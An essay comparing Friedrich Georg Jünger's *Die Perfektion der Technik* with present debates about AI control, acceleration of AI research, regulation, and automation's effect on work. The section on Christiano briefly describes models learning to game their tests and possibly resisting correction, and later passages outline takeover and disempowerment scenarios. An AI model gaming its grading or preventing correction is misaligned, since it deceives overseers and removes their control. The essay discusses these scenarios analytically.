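# Friedrich Georg Jünger's critique of technology and present-day debates about AI

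## Friedrich Georg Jünger and his book on technology

Friedrich Georg Jünger (1898–1977) was a German poet, novelist and essayist, and the younger brother of the writer Ernst Jünger. His best-known book, *Die Perfektion der Technik*, is a long essay on modern technology, written in 1939 and published in 1946. In it he argues that machines save neither labour nor resources, that the effort to perfect them has no purpose beyond itself, and that the people who run them gradually fit their lives to the machines. His examples are power looms, railways, diesel ships and radio sets. He never wrote about artificial intelligence (AI), but a few later readers have used the book in disputes about whether people can stay in control of machines that run by themselves.

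### From nationalist to critic of technology

Jünger volunteered for the German army in 1916 and was seriously wounded in Flanders the following year. After the war he studied law, moved to Berlin and joined the nationalist circle around the magazine *Widerstand* ("Resistance"). In 1926 he published *Der Aufmarsch des Nationalismus* ("The Marching Up of Nationalism"), a manifesto for a revolutionary nationalist state. He already thought that technology followed a dangerous course of its own, but he believed that human will would eventually control the weapons it produced.

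He began to give up that belief in the later 1920s. In his master's thesis at the University of Grenoble, *Friedrich Georg Jünger, Die Perfektion der Technik* (2017), Nicolas Marchioni describes it as the common view that technology is neutral and that people can use it for any end. Marchioni dates Jünger's distance from National Socialism to the early 1930s. The Gestapo questioned Jünger about his poem "Der Mohn" ("The Poppy", 1934) and questioned him again in 1937, when it arrested his associate Ernst Niekisch. Jünger left Berlin that year. Thomas Crew, in *Interview on F. G. Jünger*, counts the book among the works of "inner emigration", the usual term for the stance of writers who rejected the Nazi regime but stayed in Germany. Jünger remained a man of the right, though he had no more faith in capitalism than in socialism. He thought the choice between "machine capitalism" and "machine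 socialism" was an illusion, since both would run the same machines.

The European Conservative's review of a new edition quotes Jünger's recollection that the war dead of Flanders had shocked him less than "the man-made transformations of whole landscapes".

His brother Ernst had drawn the opposite lesson from the same war. In *Der Arbeiter* (*The Worker*, 1932), Ernst described a new type of human being who would live in harmony with modern technology and use it to mobilise the whole world. Marchioni calls Friedrich Georg's book the photographic negative of that work. The comparison is apt because the brothers largely agree on the facts, although Ernst expected people to master technology and Friedrich Georg expected them to become its servants. Like Ernst, Friedrich Georg writes that technology mobilises everything that used to stand still, including people, and he treats the soldier in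 an industrial battle as a kind of worker, since both serve machines.

Marchioni names two other direct influences. In a 1913 speech, the philosopher Ludwig Klages had attacked industrial progress as an orgy of devastation, and Oswald Spengler had written in *Man and Technics* (1931) that human beings were becoming the slaves of their own creation. The book's pessimism was therefore not new in 1939, but Jünger added a more detailed account of how this servitude comes about in the factory and the household.

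### The text and its title

Jünger wrote the book in the spring and summer of 1939. According to Marchioni, a first version circulated among friends of the two brothers from 1940. The Hamburg publisher Benno Ziegler agreed to publish it, but British bombs destroyed the first printed copies in 1942. Jünger revised the text, and in 1943 Vittorio Klostermann of Frankfurt took it over and had 3,000 copies printed. Nearly all of those burned in a British raid on Freiburg on 27 November 1944. Klostermann published the book in March 1946. Many of its first reviewers took it for a reaction to the war, although Jünger had finished the first version before the war began.

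The book appeared in English as *The failure of technology* (1949), translated by F. D. Wieck. Jünger heavily expanded the German text for the fourth edition of 1953. In the German text that Marchioni quotes, Jünger compares Manchester with Los Alamos and with Richland, the town beside the Hanford plutonium works, and concludes that Manchester was more cheerful. The matching page of the English translation, reprinted by the blogger varapanno in *The machine organization gives nothing* (2022), mentions Manchester but not the atomic towns. Jünger cannot have written the lines about those towns in 1939, and they probably date from the 1953 revision. Anyone crediting him with foresight therefore has to check which edition a sentence comes from.

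The philosopher Martin Heidegger read the text in May 1942, and Crew considers it crucial to Heidegger's philosophy of technology. Zimmerman, however, holds in *Jünger e a Gestalt do Trabalhador* that Heidegger owed more to Ernst Jünger than to anyone else.

The German title is hard to translate. *Glass Bees in a Vanishing Garden*, a Law & Liberty essay on a novel by Ernst Jünger, explains that *Perfektion* carries little of the moral praise in the English word "perfection". It means that a process has run to completion. Friedrich Georg Jünger says that technology achieves perfection when the thinking behind it "reaches those limits which are set by its own methods". He adds that hand tools reached this point long ago. He also believed that machine technology was close to it, and he took the speed of its progress as a sign of that. This is a weak inference, since a fast process may be near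 its beginning or its end.

The book's working title, *Illusionen der Technik* ("Illusions of Technology"), describes the opening chapters better than the final title does. Jünger asks the reader to imagine a novel about a future city with moving streets, an airfield on every roof and robots that carry in the dinner. He says none of this makes the novelist a utopian, because technology could achieve all of it. The utopia starts when the novelist adds that the inhabitants know no envy, murder or adultery, which machinery could not bring about. For Jünger, an illusion is a hope that people attach to machines although no machine could fulfil it. He puts the hopes for more leisure and more wealth in the same class, which is a much bolder claim, since machines might plausibly deliver both. The book's motto, "a place for everything, and everything in its place", is an inscription from a tool shed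 and fits this way of arguing.

### The course of the argument

The book has 46 short chapters and an appendix on the two world wars. After the illusions, Jünger turns to organisation, the pillage of natural resources (*Raubbau*, extraction that uses up a resource without renewing it) and the conflict between technicians and businessmen. The eighth chapter introduces automatism. Jünger looks for its intellectual origin in Descartes, who separated mind from body and regarded animals as clockwork, and then in Newton's physics, which treats time as a uniform quantity that clocks can divide into equal parts. The middle of the book deals with the factory worker and with functionalism, Jünger's word for treating a person only as the carrier of a function. He then finds the same mechanical pattern in science, road traffic, sport and fairground amusements. He remarks that sport spreads in the countryside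 at about the same rate as farm machinery. In the last chapters he asks what the world will look like once technology is perfect, and expects pillage on a planetary scale and perhaps total war.

Jünger was a poet, and his essay argues from examples and images far more than from figures. Many of its chapters could be reordered without much harm. Readers disagree about whether he leaves a way out. Marchioni finds none and calls the book's pessimism manifest. Crew thinks that Jünger refused fatalism. The European Conservative points to a passage in which Jünger asks every "man of spirit" to practise watchfulness, though that is advice to individuals and does not change the machines.

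### Technology, apparatus, organisation, technician, automatism

*Technology* (*Technik*) is Jünger's broadest term. It covers machines and methods, the way people are organized around them, and the way of thinking that produces all of these. A craftsman's tools are not technology in this sense, because he guides them by hand from moment to moment.

The *apparatus* is the material part, the connected machines and installations that a society has come to depend on, such as power stations, factories, railways and ships.

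Jünger defines *technical organisation* as the whole effect that the development of machinery has on human beings. On a 30,000-ton motor ship, for example, the size and equipment determine how many people serve, what each of them does and when. He extends the idea well beyond the workplace. Someone who has a telephone installed acquires a useful object but also joins a network that a central office administers, and the same goes for gas, water and electricity.

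The *technician* is often an engineer, but Jünger uses the word for anyone who judges things only by how well they work technically. The businessman, by contrast, wants profit. The technician will ruin a profitable factory if it stands in the way of a better process, and cares as little for the capitalist's welfare as for the worker's. In a passage preserved in the Polish edition, *Perfekcja techniki* (Jünger, 2016), he calls technicians as dogmatic as theologians. He says people fail to notice the dogma because each invention makes the previous one obsolete, which looks like open-mindedness. The technician is a type, and few real engineers can ignore a budget for long. But Jünger claims that the type wins in the long run because a business that refuses the better process goes under. This argument relies on competition, and so on the businessman's fear of loss as much as the technician's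 zeal.

*Automatism* is the growing tendency of technical processes to run by themselves. Jünger regards it as the main feature of modern technology and the one that distinguishes it from the technology of every earlier age. He defines an automaton as something that works without a guiding hand and repeats the same operation uniformly, as a gramophone record always plays the same piece. The requirement of uniform repetition is dated, because a present-day language model works without a guiding hand but can answer the same question differently each time. Jünger did not have such a machine in mind.

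A weaving mill, which Jünger mentions several times, shows how the terms fit together. The looms, the engine that drives them and the railway that brings the cotton belong to the apparatus. The technician is the engineer who replaced the hand looms with power looms because they weave faster, without much thought for what becomes of the hand weavers. Automatism means that the new looms throw the shuttle without a human hand, while the weaver only watches them and repairs faults. When every step from raw cotton to finished cloth runs this way, Jünger says, the factory itself has become an automaton. The looms do not tire, so the weavers must work in shifts, keep to the clock and repeat their movements evenly. Shifts, clocks and rules make up the technical organisation. Jünger compares the worker's tie to the machine with a rigid artificial limb, which is attached to the body but also dictates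 how the body moves.

Jünger thinks accidents make the arrangement visible. Suppose a weaver dozes off and the loom crushes a hand. *His failure to control his automaton with automatic regularity* (varapanno, 2022) reprints the English passage in which Jünger writes that such accidents happen "precisely where we are human", through fatigue, sleep or a wandering mind. The law then punishes the operator for negligence, and so it too has become part of the technical organisation. In support, Jünger claims, without giving figures, that accidents in industry and traffic increase as mechanisation advances, until they exceed the casualties of war. He adds that no invention, however clever, can eliminate such accidents, and concludes that a basic mismatch between the operator and the machine must cause them. But an invention may still make accidents much rarer, as a loom would if it stopped whenever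 a hand came too close.

Jünger uses the word "technology" so broadly that his argument covers a great deal but is hard to test. Trade unions might seem to be a defence against the factory, but he counts them as organisation, and therefore as one more tie to the machine. Similarly, he takes the need to fence off nature reserves as proof that the land around them is being destroyed. Both remarks have some truth in them, but if every remedy counts as a further symptom, it is difficult to say what evidence could count against him.

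### Readers who connect Jünger with AI

Few writings link Jünger to AI, and most of those are about digital technology in general. The European Conservative sees a forecast of homes full of smart devices in his description of the modern house as a "machine for living", whose inhabitants suffer from every breakdown in the supply. The comparison is fair, but it concerns dependence on a network and would apply equally to a house whose most advanced device was a boiler. Crew goes a little further and writes that in the digital era "the human hive is all but built". The hive is an image for a society whose members work together as automatically as bees. Jünger later called such a society the technological collective. Crew does not mention AI or argue for the claim.

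The Law & Liberty essay mentions AI only in passing, as one of several developments that blur the line between people and machines. Its subject is Ernst Jünger's novel *The Glass Bees* (1957), in which an industrialist builds robot bees that drain flowers so thoroughly that real bees would starve. The essay uses Friedrich Georg's idea of perfection to interpret the novel, then applies that idea mainly to electric cars and other green technology.

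Marchioni's thesis comes closest to the present debate. It opens with the Singularity, the supposed moment at which artificial intelligence overtakes human intelligence, and with the case that the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia made against it in 2017. Ganascia argued that such forecasts have often been wrong, and that nobody can derive a sudden break from Moore's law, which describes a regular growth in computing power. He also argued that even machines that learn are bound to the categories and goals of the people who prepared their training examples, so they cannot give themselves their own laws. Marchioni contrasts this with the fears of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and with a June 2017 report that Facebook engineers had disconnected two chatbots after the programs developed a language of their own. The Facebook case is poor evidence for the autonomy of machines because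 the engineers could still switch the programs off, even though nobody had planned what they did.

Marchioni takes the thesis's guiding question, how much control humans have over technology, from this dispute and applies it to Jünger's book. Marchioni connects the Singularity to Jünger through the word "perfection", describing it as the point at which AI would be so complete that it became autonomous. This fits Jünger badly, because he considers technology perfect when nothing remains to be improved, whereas believers in the Singularity usually expect improvement to speed up from that point.

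Ganascia's remark about laws is a better comparison. Jünger also writes that the apparatus has "its own laws", but he means the conditions people must meet to keep it running, such as the weaver's even pace at the loom. Ganascia denies that a machine can choose its own goals. Jünger could have agreed without changing his book, because in his argument the weaver has to keep up with looms that choose nothing.

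## Technology without a purpose, and the loss of human control over AI

Jünger thinks that nobody decides how looms develop either, at least not beyond the next improvement. His argument starts from "perfection", which he defines by the limits of technical methods, without reference to users or benefits. Yet The European Conservative quotes him as calling the striving for perfection the "leitmotiv" of technology. The subtitle of the English edition, *Perfection Without Purpose*, makes the omission explicit, though the German title has no equivalent.

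Jünger accepts that machines are useful. In a chapter that Marchioni quotes, he writes that cause and purpose work together so closely in any apparatus that nobody can separate them. A carburettor has a purpose, and so does the car around it. But Jünger asks whether it serves any purpose for every adult in a large country to own and drive a car. That question goes beyond technology, and he says the technician has never asked it. The technician gains from every additional car, so he perfects the car without caring what more cars do to everything else.

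People bought cars because they wanted to travel, but none of them decided that shops should move to the edge of town or that children should stop playing in the street. Jünger's claim is plausible if it means that many small purposes need not add up to a common one. But he goes further, warning against assuming that technical order achieves anything except the regulation of its own expansion, and he leaves it to anyone who disagrees to prove that it does. He adds that showing that a machine improves the organisation of work, or that better organisation helps the machine, does not prove this, because the argument is circular. He is right about that, but a defender of technology can point to many results outside the circle, such as a fall in child mortality after a town gets clean water. On The European Conservative's reading, Jünger would call such results incidental, because technology may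 at times promote human goals without having them as its purpose.

### The argument for self-expansion

Jünger spreads his argument over several chapters. It has three premises:

1. Technical thinking judges success only by technical standards.
2. Each improvement makes people dependent on it and needs more organisation, which in turn calls for more apparatus.
3. Those who could set limits from outside, chiefly the economist and the statesman, either lose to the technician or adopt the technician's methods.

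He concludes that the apparatus keeps growing although nobody has chosen an end for it.

The technician's indifference to the number of cars illustrates the first premise. Jünger adds that technology lacks leading minds who could survey its development as a whole. Such a survey requires independence, which he does not trust any specialist to have, because every specialist serves some technical organisation.

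The second premise describes a loop. A car needs filling stations, paved roads, a licensing office and traffic police. Once shops and employers rely on customers and staff who drive, a household without a car struggles. More people buy cars, the roads fill up, and the authorities build wider roads with traffic signals. In the chapter that a blog reprinted as *FG Jünger on Forms of Wealth and Technical Impoverishment* (2021), Jünger names want as a second cause of expansion, alongside the technician's urge for power. Not all dependence creates this loop. Every town depends on its water mains, but a town of constant size can use the same network for decades. Dependence produces growth only where each solution brings a new problem, and Jünger does not explain why that must always happen.

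Jünger bases the third premise partly on competition, which ruins the businessman who refuses a better process. On politics, he writes that "the technician is no statesman". The European Conservative takes this to mean that a statesman reconciles competing goods, whereas the technician removes whichever goods are in the way. In *Friedrich Georg Jünger* (2016), a short note on the book, dusan says that technology will bring "the downfall of the state". A change of owner would not help either, since capitalists and socialists would run the same machines. Jünger makes this point about poverty, which he thinks persists under any owner, but it also rules out a political remedy for technology's lack of purpose. The argument depends mostly on this third premise, since a society with an authority strong enough to restrain technology could live with the other two.

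### Three meanings of losing control

In debates about AI, "loss of control" refers to several problems in which people can no longer direct or stop AI systems, or the development of AI, when they want to.

Jünger describes a technological process that nobody directs, even though each machine in it may work exactly as its operator intends. The driver can brake and the weaver can stop the loom, but neither decides where the process as a whole is going.

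Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, fears machines that do not obey. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). Training rewards a model for a high score, which is not the same as being helpful. For instance, a model rewarded for making a program pass its tests may learn to write code that recognises the tests. Christiano worries that models are learning to game their grading. A model that is capable enough could also protect its score by preventing people from correcting it.

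*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and co-authors, January 2025) argues that humans could lose control without a disobedient machine or a sudden takeover. Governments have always needed taxpayers and soldiers, and companies have needed workers and customers, which has given ordinary people some leverage even where they had no vote. If AI systems do the work and the fighting, that leverage shrinks, and institutions may drift away from what people want without anyone intending it. These losses of leverage can reinforce one another, since a company that needs few workers can still spend its wealth on influencing the law.

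*Gradual Disempowerment*, like Jünger's critique, describes a process with no culprit, but it gives people nearly the opposite role. Jünger's weaver cannot leave the loom because it will not run without him, whereas Kulveit and co-authors see the trouble starting when machines no longer need people to run them.

A thought experiment in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) only partly fits Jünger's critique. An AI system whose single goal is to make paperclips turns the whole planet into a paperclip factory at the expense of human life. Like Jünger's technician, the system is indifferent to everything else, but it has an end, which Jünger's apparatus lacks. Efficiency is a relation between a result and what it takes to produce it, so nobody can call a process efficient without saying what counts as the result. The paperclip system is efficient as a whole, while only the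 parts of Jünger's apparatus are efficient, each by its own measure.

The remedies differ as well. Bostrom wants programmers to give such a machine human values before it becomes too capable to correct, which is a hard but definite problem. Jünger's apparatus has no goal to rewrite, because nobody gave it one. The paperclip machine kills people by pursuing its purpose, which also counts against the hope readers might take from the English subtitle, that technology would be safe if only it had a purpose.

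### Ellul and the claim that control has already gone

The fullest attempt to apply this kind of criticism to AI draws on Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French sociologist and lay theologian, rather than on Jünger. In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, Ellul uses "technique" to mean every method rationally developed for efficiency, in offices as much as in factories. Heystee (2023) uses this idea in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, published in *Analecta Hermeneutica*, to argue that technological development may already be out of control, meaning that it acts against human interests or purposes and has no obvious way of returning to their service.

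The argument starts from what Ellul calls automatism, meaning that the choice of method becomes automatic, whereas Jünger uses the word for self-running machines. Once engineers have calculated which method is most efficient, they have no more to decide than whether four is greater than three. Success then encourages wider use, and each new use raises technical problems that only more technique can solve. Heystee gives the example of AI programs for image recognition and language processing, which engineers developed because earlier inventions had produced more data than people could handle, and which create difficulties of their own. Ellul's account supplies the missing reason for Jünger's second premise. In the foreword to Ellul's book, the sociologist Robert K. Merton makes a point that parallels Jünger's third premise: economists replace doctrine with procedure, and politics becomes a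 contest between rival techniques.

Heystee refuses to call technology "rogue" because a rogue machine would be an opponent, whereas most people cooperate with technique. Their schooling and jobs have taught them to want what it offers, so there is no machine to switch off. Heystee thinks that Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group, mistake the danger when they imagine one identifiable future system, and expects calls for a pause in AI research to be ignored. But Heystee does not dismiss their scenario, and defers to technical experts on how likely it is.

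But if people have come to want what technique provides, technique does not act against their present purposes and no longer fits Heystee's definition. Heystee needs a standard of human interests independent of what people now say they want, and the paper does not provide one.

The main historical example is weaker still. Ellul held that atomic research had to produce the bomb before it could produce nuclear power, and Heystee repeats this claim to argue that nobody can take the good parts of technique and leave the rest. But Enrico Fermi's team ran a reactor in Chicago in 1942, more than two years before the first bomb exploded. The bomb came before the power station because a government at war paid for it first. Canada and Japan later built nuclear power stations without ever building a bomb.

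### AI that speeds up AI research

AI research tests Jünger's second premise more directly, because AI models now help to build their successors. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had access to internal data at the AI company Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI that helps with the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, which also writes most of the company's code, led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models.

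These figures describe a more direct feedback loop than Jünger's. In his account, an improvement leads to more apparatus because people come to need it, while here the improved machine does part of the engineering. METR estimated speed and did not test dependence, meaning whether Anthropic's researchers could still manage without Claude. "Well-specified" tasks are those with a clear measure of success. A reader of Jünger would expect technical thinking to advance fastest on such tasks, and Christiano expects models to learn to game the measure.

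Anthropic was also aware of the acceleration. Its safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects the speed-up. In its amended S-1 securities filing (November 2026), Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. That last point is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate of a speed-up that had already happened, unless the threshold requires more than a doubling. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

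Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. The redaction may be a sincere attempt to slow the field down, but it also protects Anthropic's lead.

### What drives the spending

If Jünger's third premise is right, the people who manage the money cannot restrain the people who build the machines. Anthropic's finances seem at first to support this. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026) reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that quarter's rate.

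Expected profit explains more of this than one might think. Revenue had grown twelvefold in a year. The operating loss was about 3% of revenue and followed a quarter with an operating profit. Investors who expected even part of that growth to continue could approve such commitments without any love of machines, so explaining them does not require Jünger's technician, who is indifferent to profit.

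The hurry seems to come more from rivalry. Anthropic blamed its loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, and a company without competitors might have waited for cheaper capacity, although unmet customer demand would also explain the rush. Technical ambition is the hardest motive to isolate, because founders would sign many of the same contracts whether they wanted the best model or the most money.

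The company's ownership fits Jünger's critique better. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026), public shareholders will have almost no control. A trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. A holding company of the seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Ordinary investors would therefore find it hard to stop an ambitious plan because of its cost, and equally hard to stop the founders from giving up revenue for safety.

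Judging by this one company, profit probably explains the scale of the spending and rivalry explains its speed. The motive matters because an agreement between companies could work if each would slow down provided the others did, but it would change little if engineers press on because they recognise only technical standards.

### Necessity or choice

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers thought that Jünger had mistaken his period's reaction to war for a natural necessity of technology. This objection doesn't fit the dates if Jaspers meant the Second World War, but it is stronger if he meant the First. Jünger had seen in Flanders how governments could direct a whole industry towards destruction, and states at war tend to adopt any method that works, for fear that the enemy will adopt it first. In *The Origin and Goal of History* (1949), Jaspers held that technology is a means, neither good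 nor evil in itself, and that everything depends on what people make of it.

The same disagreement came up at an American conference in the early 1960s. According to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, the editor of the conference papers wanted people to put technology "in the control of reason", while Ellul, who sent an essay but did not attend, doubted that anyone still could. Some later history favours the editor. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 although they still worked, which is hard to explain if nobody can refuse an efficient technique. Jünger could answer that Germany had only changed its power supply and remained as dependent on the grid as before. The closures therefore show that people can reject part of the apparatus, but not whether they can choose a direction for the whole.

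Jaspers's objection is also uncomfortable for those who want to slow AI down. If war produced the compulsion that Jünger took for a law of technology, a race between companies or states may produce it again in peacetime.

### Attempts to set the pace

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Jünger did not expect specialists to look beyond their task. Many of the signatories presumably do the kind of specialist work he had in mind, so the letter is evidence that he underrated them.

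Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. These rivals endorsed together what none of them had done alone, which fits the explanation that rivalry had kept them from slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but he also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, which would interrupt the loop at the point where METR found the acceleration.

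David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios (December 2026) reported in *AI leaders beg*. The term means that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than a new one. But a power to block risky training would first affect the companies with the strongest models, including Amodei's. Even if Sacks is right, the plan would show business using the state against competitors, whereas Jünger expected the technician to defeat both business and the state.

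Congress has not yet acted. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) counts three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) estimates that the length of software task a model can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the length would grow 32-fold in those 18 months. This slowness is a better reason to doubt that statesmen can control AI than Jünger's claim that the statesman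 ends up thinking like a technician.

Governments still have some power over AI, however. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Forcing a withdrawal is different from the work of the traffic policeman who keeps the cars moving, although Jünger would probably have counted both as technical organisation. His complaint about purpose is harder to answer, because the three bills deal with danger and speed and leave it to the companies and their customers to decide what advanced AI is for.

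Jünger proposed no law or movement. He thought even trade unions tied people to the machine, and he could have said the same of an open letter with 1,100 signatures. He recommended a "comprehensive and penetrating" watchfulness to people who want to remain more than cogs. This may help someone decide how much of their life to hand over to a machine, but it is of little use for following what happens inside an AI laboratory. Even METR, which had access to internal data, could publish only what Anthropic did not redact.

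## Work, leisure and wealth under automation

Jünger's claims about leisure, wealth and the factory worker are easier to check than his claims about purpose, because historians have reconstructed working hours and incomes for the whole industrial period.

### The labour that moves elsewhere

Jünger argues that technical progress constantly increases the total amount of work. A power loom saves the weaver labour compared with a hand loom, but Jünger considers technical organisation as a whole rather than the single machine. Other people had to build the loom, and it needs mechanics, fuel and a railway. In his view, the weaver's burden moves to jobs that machines cannot do, and it grows there because the machines need people to serve them.

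Taken literally, this is true. Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues (2025), in *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work*, estimate that annual working hours per head of the world's population, excluding housework, fell from about 1,300 in 1800 to about 800 in 2025. The population grew from roughly one billion to more than eight, so total hours rose about fivefold. But this rise doesn't show that people have less leisure, because the work is shared among many more people. Hours per worker fell from about 3,200 a year, or more than 60 a week without holidays, to about 2,100.

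Andreescu and colleagues find large falls in working hours in every region of the world. If rich countries had merely pushed their work onto poor ones, hours would have risen somewhere to match. In France, annual hours per worker fell from 3,168 in 1870 to 1,443 in 2000, according to Our World in Data's *Annual working hours per worker* (2025). The two figures are not quite comparable, because the series joins early data for full-time production workers outside farming to later data for all employees and the self-employed. Still, modern sources for 2000 differ by at most 200 hours, far less than the fall of 1,725.

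Jünger's argument fits the early stages of industrialisation better. Working hours rose in Europe in the early nineteenth century, and there is a similar pattern across countries today. The NBER's *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time* (2025), a summary of research by Amory Gethin and Emmanuel Saez on 160 countries, reports that farm workers work around 40 hours a week at every level of development, while factory workers in middle-income countries average around 50. Hours per adult rise from 23 a week in low-income countries to 26 in upper-middle-income ones, then fall to 20 in the richest.

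Even in rich countries, leisure may have grown less than the fall in hours per worker suggests. In *A Century of Work and Leisure*, Ramey and Francis counted housework and schooling as well as jobs in the United States, and found that leisure per person grew by only four or five hours a week in about a century. Women's paid hours rose as men's fell, and school took up most of the hours that young people no longer worked. In an article for the IMF (2026), Gethin attributes the shorter working hours of the young and the old mainly to schools and public pensions, and much less to people wanting more leisure as they grow richer.

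Machines made shorter working hours possible but did not determine how short they would be. Americans and Germans produce almost the same amount per hour, and Americans produce more per head only because they work longer. Worldwide, output per hour has risen about 24-fold since 1800 and output per head about 15-fold, so people have given up more than a third of what they could have produced in order to work less. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes expected hours to fall much further, to 15 a week. The data therefore refute the claim that mechanisation must increase the work each person does, but not the weaker claim that machines bring no leisure unless people secure it by other means.

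Jünger also distinguishes leisure from time off, and leisure in his sense cannot be measured in hours. A man on holiday has a limited stretch of time and knows when it ends, while a man at leisure does not feel time pressing on him, whether he is busy or idle. By this standard, five weeks of paid holiday contain no leisure. But a peasant racing to bring in the harvest before the rain had none either, so it is hard to blame machines for its absence.

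### Riches as being and riches as having

Jünger writes that riches are either a being or a having. In the first sense they are a gift of nature, a kind of rank and freedom that nobody can earn or lose, which is why Homer can call a beggar a king. In the second they are possessions, which their owner may be unable to enjoy. Jünger supports the first sense by pointing out that the German *reich* (rich) shares a root with *Reich* (realm) and the Latin *rex* (king). He says this link holds in all Indo-European languages, but the ordinary Latin word for rich, *dives*, is unrelated to *rex*.

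Jünger accepts that people can acquire riches in the second sense, and he admires Aristotle's definition of them as an abundance of tools. But he says that Aristotle was not thinking of machinery, and that technology is really rationalisation, the reorganising of work so that the same result takes less labour, time or material. He argues that people rationalise when they are short of something, so every rationalisation is a sign of want and cannot produce abundance. This inference confuses motive with result, because rationalisation can end the shortage that prompted it, as digging a well does for a family that lacks water.

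Jünger also argues that if higher output made people rich, greater freedom, happiness and abundance would be visible everywhere, and he sees no trace of them. He attributes past prosperity to a few European nations' early lead, which shrank as mechanisation spread, and says that progress enriched only a small group of industrialists, entrepreneurs and inventors.

Jünger is wrong here. Andreescu and colleagues put world output per head at about €900 in 1800 and €14,000 in 2025, at constant prices. The advantage of having machines did not disappear as they spread, either. Output per hour grew by 3.4% a year in Europe between 1950 and 1990 and by 4.4% a year in East Asia after 1990, mostly because of China, and the United States did not grow poorer in the meantime. Averages can hide a few great fortunes, but Jünger himself complains that the technician wants every adult to own a car, which is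 hard to reconcile with the idea that the system enriches only industrialists.

This is why the second claim depends so heavily on the distinction. If riches are a quality of character, income figures are irrelevant and machines cannot make anyone rich, though few engineers ever promised that they could. The claim becomes alarming only when a reader who agrees that money is not nobility also concludes that the machine age is poor in the ordinary sense. One part of Jünger's argument holds despite the income data. His proletarian has no homestead, grows no corn, and lives by selling the capacity to work. A higher wage makes that life more comfortable, but the worker still depends just as much on someone wanting to buy the work.

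### Unions and the worker as a function

When a job consists of a fixed operation, it is no longer connected to the person who does it. Jünger says this makes workers more mobile and therefore easier to command, since the organisation can put them anywhere in its plan, if necessary against their will. They also lose their say over how the work is done.

Jünger thinks trade unions also tie workers to the machine, but he concedes that they did some good. Complete freedom of contract had left workers slavishly dependent on their employers, and the right to organise helped. But he thinks no union can loosen the worker's dependence on the machine. The European Conservative quotes his remark that workers who unite "unwillingly fulfill a condition of technical progress", namely that everything must be organised. Jünger adds that labour movements are weak wherever mechanical work is rare, and that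 workers want to take over the apparatus because they mistakenly believe this would make their lives easier.

A wage agreement illustrates Jünger's point. To negotiate a rate for lathe operators, a union must agree with the employer on what a lathe operator does, so the union helps define the function. In 1950 the United Auto Workers signed a five-year contract with General Motors that gave workers pensions and regular raises but left the company in control of production.

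The history of working hours is evidence against Jünger's expectation that more technical organisation would mean more work. Andreescu and colleagues date most of the reduction in hours to between 1860 and 1980, when unions and workers' parties were growing, and find that it went furthest in Europe, where the movement was strongest. The case for crediting the labour movement rests largely on this timing. But the NBER summary also reports that a change from no formal employment to universal formal employment is associated with a fall in hours of close to 50%, and the strictest workplace rules with about 20% fewer hours. These are correlations between countries, and rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways. They are still evidence against Jünger, because contracts and workplace rules are technical organisation in his sense.

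A weaver whose union has won the eight-hour day spends fewer hours at the loom but does the same work there. Unions have had far more success in changing the length of work than its content. Exceptions include the 2023 Writers Guild of America contract, under which studios cannot require a writer to use AI.

### Engineers, raters and managers

Programming is the clearest case of AI changing the content of a job. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, October 2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line.

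This work resembles that of the weaver who watches the looms and repairs faults. But the engineers decide what the program should do and can throw the result away, so they are more like the technician who installed the looms. The volume of code is more worrying, because nobody can read 45 times as much as carefully as before. Automatic tests and other AI systems presumably do much of the checking, so an engineer may be responsible for a process he or she understands only in outline.

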